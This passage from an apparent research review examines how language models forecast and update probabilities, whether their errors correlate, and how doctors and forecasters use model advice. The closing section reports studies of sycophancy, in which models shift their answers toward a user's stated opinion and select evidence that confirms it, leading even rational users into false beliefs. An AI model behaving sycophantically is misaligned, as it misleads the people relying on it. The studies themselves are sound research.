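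Web search improved every model's overall skill but made some forecasts worse. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on political questions without search (−0.005) but fell well behind when it could search (−0.48). The drop could be due to overreaction to news, as in Qwen2.5-7B, but there were only 30 political markets and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) follows two trained forecasting agents as they do research. Their last recorded forecasts were generally better than their first. In one case, an agent had to forecast whether a price would reach $188 in a certain week. It found a daily high of $189.33 and answered 98%. It then read that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 45% over several steps.

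That change divides the odds by about 60, although the agent had learned only that its main piece of evidence might not count, and nothing new about the price itself. Textbook problems state which evidence is relevant, so they don't test whether a model can judge this for itself.

Using software to combine the evidence can also improve a revision. In *LEAP* (2026), a model judges each piece of evidence separately, and an explicit Bayesian calculation turns those judgments into a forecast. This improved accuracy for several models when the evidence was held fixed. By contrast, prompting 2024 models to do the whole Bayesian calculation themselves made their forecasts worse.

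Such systems can still count overlapping evidence more than once. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) addresses this by giving the model a summary of earlier evidence when it judges each new item. Removing the summary worsened the Brier score by 0.006, but the 95% interval ran from −0.012 to 0.029, so the benefit is uncertain.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

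Asking several models adds little if they share the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this on three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They answered 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, using only the title and background. Their Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community.

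All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" outcomes, by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. This could be base-rate neglect, if the models gave too little weight to how often the status quo continues. They might also favor whatever event a question names, in which case they would overestimate the opposite outcome too when asked about it.

Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. As a check, Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three models were both extremely confident and correct, and the Brier scores rose to between 0.21 and 0.25. This filter would also remove easy questions whose outcomes the models had not seen, so these scores probably make the models look worse than they were.

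Spiro's main result is that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after the filter. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always say 50% both have errors of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though their forecasts provide no information.

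Good forecasters have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each get a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. Each correctly answers 80% or 20%, depending on the clue. Their average error is −0.32 when the event happens and +0.32 when it doesn't, so the covariance of their errors is 0.32², or 0.102. Each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.16, so the correlation is 0.102/0.16 = 0.64, although their clues are related only through the event itself.

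More generally, for two equally accurate, calibrated forecasters whose evidence is independent once the outcome is given,

correlation of errors = Brier score / (share of "yes" outcomes × share of "no" outcomes)

With the models' Brier scores and an even split of outcomes, this gives correlations of roughly 0.7, and a less even split would give higher ones. This is only a rough benchmark because the models weren't well calibrated, but most of the 0.77 could come from the shared outcome. A second forecast can still help when the correlation is high. In the example, where the correlation is 0.64, combining the two forecasts with Bayes' rule lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12.

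Lee and colleagues ignored the sign of the errors when they compared each model with the market, and found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41. Ignoring the sign only partly solves the problem. It would correctly reduce the correlation to zero in the example with two clues. But two forecasters who always say 30% would still have a correlation of 1, because both miss by 0.7 on every "yes" and by 0.3 on every "no".

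A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Even then, some agreement wouldn't be a sign of error, because models with the same public information should make similar forecasts.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Consistency checks apply the coherence test described earlier to forecasts, so they can find errors before the outcomes are known. Lee and colleagues cite work by Paleka and colleagues (2024) that uses such checks on forecasters.

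Some of these checks are directly relevant to updating. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a central bank will cut interest rates. It puts the chance of a recession at 30% if the bank cuts rates and 20% if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of a recession should be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20%, or 26%. If the model gives 35% when asked about a recession directly, its conditional forecasts imply that it should lower that figure whether or not the bank cuts rates. The forecasts are inconsistent, because a forecaster who expects to lower a probability in either case should already have lowered it.

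Conditional forecasts, the questions that begin with "if", ask for P(H|E) before anyone knows whether E will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on these questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and the institute is working on a new benchmark to measure the gap.

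## Do people who forecast with a model's help inherit its errors or correct their own?

People who use a model's help inherit some of its errors and correct some of their own. In most experiments, they became more accurate, but bad advice misled some of them, and they rejected much of the good advice. In a 2026 trial, when GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis to doctors who had made a wrong one, they corrected it only about half the time. In a 2025 trial, errors that researchers planted in GPT-4o's advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 percentage points. No experiment appears to have measured whether base-rate neglect passes from a model to its users.

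A model's answer is evidence for the forecaster, so Bayes' rule applies to it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% probability, and a model then predicts that it will happen. If the model predicts this for 80% of the events that happen and 20% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the forecaster should raise the probability to 63%. If the forecaster and the model rely on the same news reports, the increase should be smaller.

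### A good adviser and a deliberately bad one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. Everyone had to consult an AI assistant at least once but could ignore what it said. Two assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told one to advise like a superforecaster, by starting from how often similar events had happened (the base rate), adjusting for the case at hand and stating its uncertainty. They told the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model that they told not to give forecasts.

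The table compares the two advisers' forecasts with the average errors of the people who used each adviser. The users' errors are in units of the control group's spread on each question, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Question | Good adviser's own forecast | Bad adviser's own forecast | Users' error: control | Users' error: good adviser | Users' error: bad adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
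| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in one day | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
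| Dollar's price in rubles | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Averaged over the six questions, errors were 24% lower than the control group's with the good adviser and 28% lower with the bad one, which was not a significant difference between the advisers. This result depended heavily on the question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on its network, which many participants seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The bad adviser's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, errors were 41% lower with the good adviser and 29% lower with the bad one, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question after seeing the data, so the comparison without it is less reliable than the planned one.

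The design can't show whether people filtered out the bad advice or followed it and still gained from the information that came with it. The flights question suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The bad adviser's forecast was 46% too high, yet its users had almost no error by the study's measure. That measure's scale depends on the control group's spread, which was presumably wide because many people had no idea how many flights there are. If the true number were 100,000, a forecast of 146,000 would be poor advice, but it would greatly help someone who was about to guess 5,000 or 2 million.

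Asking for an estimate both before and after the advice would have separated the two explanations. The weight a user gives to the advice is then

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 80,000 flights, hears 146,000 and ends at 113,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A user who filters advice well would give the bad adviser a lower weight than the good one. The experiment recorded only final estimates, not the starting estimates needed to calculate these weights. Participants also estimated quantities without being given a prior or any evidence, so the experiment can't show whether they came to neglect base rates.

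The control group's model was weaker and also refused to forecast, so the gain could come from GPT-4 Turbo's greater ability or simply from being given a number. Everyone had an assistant, so the experiment doesn't compare forecasting with AI help to forecasting without it, as Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge.

### Who gained, and what happened to the crowd

Less skilled workers have gained the most from AI in several other kinds of work, including customer support and consulting. Schoenegger and colleagues found no such difference among forecasters. But they measured skill with only three short probability questions and a guess about other people's answers. The half of participants who scored higher on this measure were not significantly more accurate on the main questions, so the measure barely detects skill and the result is weak evidence about who benefits from advice.

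Question difficulty made no significant difference in the planned analysis. With the hash-rate question excluded, the bad adviser helped significantly less on hard questions. But participants had rated only two questions as hard, including the hash-rate one, so this result depends on a single hard question, about migrants, where the bad adviser's own forecast was almost six times the true number.

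Biased advice can reduce people's average error and still make the group's median forecast worse. Individual errors tend to cancel when a group takes its median forecast, but not if everyone makes the same error. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 50, 100 and 210. Their average error is 53, and their median is right. If a biased adviser persuades all three to say 140, their average error falls to 40, but their median is now off by 40.

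Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Across all six questions, the bad adviser's group had the lowest median error, at 0.41, against 0.52 for the good adviser's group and 0.55 for the control group. Without the hash rate question, the bad adviser's group had the highest, at 0.28, against 0.11 for the good adviser's group and 0.15 for the control group. So on those five questions, the bad adviser lowered the average error but nearly doubled the median error. The description of the method doesn't make clear whether these figures are errors of the median forecast or medians of the individual errors. The second would mean that the bad adviser saved some people from huge mistakes but made the typical user less accurate. Under either reading, some of the bad advice affected the forecasts.

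A group can also collect human and model forecasts separately and then combine them, so that the model doesn't influence anyone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Abels and Lenaerts (2025) on groups of 2 to 16 respondents, in which mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, and the people differed more from one another.

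### Have public forecasts moved toward the models'?

If many forecasters consult similar models, their public forecasts might drift toward the models' errors. Spiro looked for this drift on Metaculus, using the same three models as in the study of correlated errors (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, and compared the community's last forecast before November 1 with its first after February 1, 2023.

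Forecasts did move toward the models' (r = 0.20), but both could have been moving toward the truth as news came in. Spiro therefore fitted

change in community forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

The first coefficient measures movement toward the outcome, and β₂ measures any further pull toward the models. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073). If the models were 40 percentage points above the community, this would mean an extra rise of 0.9 points, though the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 2.9.

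The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its own estimate, so the lack of a significant pull is weak evidence that there is none. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance, but the published standard error implies that it would take about 1,300.

The timing is a more basic weakness, because the later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, long before GPT-4o existed. Forecasters could have consulted only an early chatbot, so the test could detect its influence only if its forecasts resembled those of the later models. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their median forecast would barely move if a minority copied a model.

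Spiro's next study compared patterns of bias across five subject categories. Before ChatGPT, people and the models overestimated events in largely the same categories (r = 0.87). Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training data and did not introduce new ones.

That may be true, but five categories are too few to establish it. The earlier correlation narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053), and it drops to about 0.55 without the technology category, which had 16 questions in that period. The later figures include six questions on health and eight on technology, and the change between periods was not significant (p = 0.92).

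People's biases and the models' biases are also calculated from the same outcomes, which inflates the correlation between them, as it did in Spiro's comparison of the models with one another. If, by chance, few of the 16 technology events happened, both people and models would seem to have overestimated how likely such events were. The published model biases appear to pool both periods, and about three quarters of the questions come from the earlier period. Shared outcomes would therefore raise the correlation more in the earlier period than in the later one, which could explain part of the apparent change.

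### When can a user count on gaining?

A user rarely knows how good a model is at the question in hand. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when such a user can be certain of gaining from its advice. In their main model, the user knows the accuracy of their own forecasts and how the model's forecasts vary with them, but not how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth. They prove that giving the model some positive weight is guaranteed to help exactly when

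γ < δ × (error variance of the user's forecast / total variance of the user's forecast)

Here γ is the highest covariance between the two errors that the user considers possible, and δ is the lowest possible covariance between the model's forecast and the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is at most zero, and any positive δ is enough. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the model has to be better, or the user worse, to make up for it.

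A simpler example shows the same trade-off. A user's forecasts are typically off by 10 points. The model's are typically off by either 5 points or 20, and the user doesn't know which. Neither is biased on average. The user decides to move a tenth of the way toward the model, so that

new error = 0.9 × user's error + 0.1 × model's error

The table gives the user's typical error (root mean square) after the move.

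| Correlation of errors | Model typically off by 5 | Model typically off by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.4 | 10.7 |

If the user's and model's errors have a correlation of zero or below, the user gains even when the model is twice as inaccurate as they are. At a correlation of 0.8, a model that inaccurate makes the user's forecast worse. When the user is 10 points too high, the model tends to be even higher, so moving toward it increases the error. Moving slightly away from the model would help in that case but hurt if the model were accurate, so no fixed weight other than zero helps in both cases.

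But a guarantee is a strict standard, and a Bayesian doesn't need one. If the user in the last row thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is the accurate one, moving a tenth of the way lowers the expected squared error from 100 to about 94. Checking the model's past forecasts would also reduce the uncertainty. Byun and Wilder show that if the user knows exactly how the forecasts and the truth are related, any new information in the model's forecast is enough for a gain.

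They then measured the correlations using GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, both from 2025. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.216 when predicting the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, and 0.963 on ForecastBench questions. The ForecastBench figure needs caution. The mean squared errors were 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model. If these are ordinary Brier scores, both did far worse than someone who always answers 50%, which doesn't fit ForecastBench's own results. A mistake in matching forecasts to outcomes would affect both sets of errors alike and raise their correlation. Even without such a mistake, measuring both sets of forecasts against the same outcomes would raise it somewhat.

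Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors more independent, such as asking it to predict and correct human errors or to reason as a contrarian. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments produced a negative correlation (−0.338, down from 0.216). On ForecastBench, the same prompt lowered the correlation from 0.963 to 0.498. On the survey experiments, it made the model's own forecasts less accurate, raising their squared error from 0.029 to 0.035, but more useful to combine with human ones. The combined forecast had 6% less squared error than the best forecast based on people alone, compared with 3% less under the ordinary prompt. On ForecastBench, combining the forecasts hardly helped under any prompt.

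### Doctors with GPT-4o and GPT-5

Some trials with doctors show more directly what people do with advice, because they record doctors' answers before and after the advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Doctors in one group gave their diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. Their final top three included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

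Accuracy in the AI group rose from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% after them. This rise overstates the benefit, since the group's first answers were much less accurate than those of the doctors who worked without AI, perhaps because the AI group put less effort into an answer they knew they could change. The randomized comparison between the two groups is fairer and gives a gain of about 20 percentage points.

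The doctors mostly erred by revising their answers too little. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of them. A doctor who knew their own success rate and GPT-5's would have deferred to the model more often. But the doctors didn't know these rates for the cases they were given, and a fluent wrong suggestion can be hard to tell from a right one.

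Bentegeac and colleagues also report that wrong suggestions almost never did harm, since only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 probably include every correct first answer, because the AI group seems to have given about 270 answers, and 25.4% of 270 is 69. GPT-5 must have been right in some of those cases, where it could not have misled anyone. The share of doctors who abandoned a right answer when GPT-5 was wrong must therefore be higher than one in 69.

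Doctors were far more vulnerable in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If both groups scored equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on each of the other three.

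Experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were simulated, so no language model was involved. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, so a Bayesian would also have come to trust the system, though perhaps not as much as the radiologists did.

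The kidney trial may have had fewer such errors because its doctors committed to an answer before seeing the advice. *From Tool to Teammate*, another trial, offers little support for this explanation. It gave doctors a customized GPT assistant as either a first or a second opinion. Compared with doctors who used conventional resources, they scored 9.9 points higher when the assistant gave its opinion first and 6.8 points higher when they gave theirs first, but the difference between the two orders was not significant. However, the trial measured overall scores, and seeing the advice first could do more harm when the advice is wrong without lowering those scores, if it also helps when the advice is right.

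Doctors don't always diagnose better when they can use a model that outperforms them. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with a language model scored only 2 points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone outscored both groups, and its score was 16 points higher than that of the doctors with conventional resources.

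All these trials scored diagnoses or reasoning, not probabilities. A doctor who raises the probability of the right diagnosis from 5% to 40% after good advice may still rank another diagnosis first, and a test that scores only the top choice would record no change. The trials therefore show that doctors often ignored good advice and sometimes followed bad advice, but not how much they changed their probabilities or how much they should have.

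### A small trial with forecasters

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people in Berkeley forecast probabilities for Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three but entered their forecasts individually. Some teams had one of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro), and others had none. Ming later sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

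| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average) | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The people who used the model to check their own guesses scored worse than those without AI, and worse than if they had always answered 50%. Someone who always forecasts with 90% confidence would score this badly if they were right only about 62% of the time. The people checking their guesses may have treated the model's agreement as independent confirmation, even though they had already shown it the guess.

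This is a plausible account of how advice makes people overconfident, but the study is weak evidence for it. Ming identified the three styles afterwards rather than assigning them at random, and two of the groups had nine people each. Together, the people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of those without it. The largest group must also have done something other than copy their models, because copying would have given them an average of about 0.055, and they scored worse than even the weakest model did alone (0.071).

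The nine best forecasters scored higher than the other AI users on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among those with it. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger trial that will assign participants to the styles where feasible.

### When the user's opinion moves the model

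Users can also influence the model. A user who mentions an opinion can shift the model's probability and then take the answer as support for that opinion. Adjusting to an opinion can be reasonable, because other people's judgments can be good evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2024 experiment in which models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate when the prompt included the median human forecast. An adjustment should therefore count as sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily, only when it is larger than the opinion justifies.

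Atwell and colleagues try to separate the two in *BASIL*. They ask for a probability given some evidence, then ask again after adding that a named stranger believes the outcome will occur, and again with "I believe" in place of the stranger. A stranger's opinion and a user's should carry similar information, so they attribute any extra movement to sycophancy. They measure it in log-odds:

extra shift = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the stranger's opinion

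The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it. The table converts the average shifts into probabilities for a model that starts at 50%.

| Model | A stranger believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
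| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

The two small Llama models barely shifted their answers in response to a stranger but shifted them a lot in response to the user. GPT-4o mini responded to both, and most of its shift would have occurred with a stranger in place of the user. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model that now has a successor, shifted least. The extra shift in response to the user was statistically significant in all six models. Some of it could still be reasonable, since a user asking about a negotiation may well know more about it than a stranger does, though this justification is weaker for moral questions.

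Atwell and colleagues also test whether the user's opinion moves a model further from the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Suppose that posterior is 70%. If the user's opinion moves the model from 80% to 85%, its error grows from 10 points to 15, but if it moves the model from 60% to 66%, the error shrinks from 10 points to 4. The results follow this pattern. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the typical error grew by 3 points where the model had already gone too far and fell by 9 where it had not gone far enough.

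The first half of that finding is true by arithmetic, because an answer that is already too high must end up further from the target if it rises. Only the size of the change is informative. The target also doesn't account for the opinion, so a model that correctly gave the opinion a little weight would count as making an error.

Training reduced the special treatment of users but not always the influence of opinions. When Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent answers, the extra shift for a user's opinion over a stranger's fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds. But the shift for a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model mostly learned to treat strangers as it treated users. Training it to prefer the more coherent of two answers left an extra shift of 0.41 for users and a shift of 0.29 for strangers.

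A sycophantic model can mislead even a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who shares a belief with a chatbot and asks for more evidence. The chatbot picks examples that fit the belief, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. In the bag problem, a user who has the mostly blue bag but has drawn one red chip would give the mostly red bag a 70% probability. Ten more random draws from the actual bag would typically give three red chips and seven blue, which lowers the probability to 7%. If a chatbot instead reports draws from the mostly red bag because the user favors it, they would typically be seven red and three blue, which raises the probability to 98.6%. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly in both cases, but uses the wrong likelihoods in the second because they don't know how the chatbot chose the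 evidence.

Knowing that a chatbot may be sycophantic protects users only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who know this but don't know how sycophantic the chatbot is. They still sometimes became confident in a false belief, but far less often than users who suspected nothing. The risk fell once the chatbot was sycophantic most of the time, because users could then detect the pattern and discount what it said. Both the users and the chatbots were simulated, so the results show that this can happen, but not how common it is.

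A user can avoid part of the problem by asking for the model's probability before giving an opinion, and by asking for evidence for and against the favored answer. The model's answer then can't depend on the user's opinion, though the user and the model may still share errors from the same public sources.
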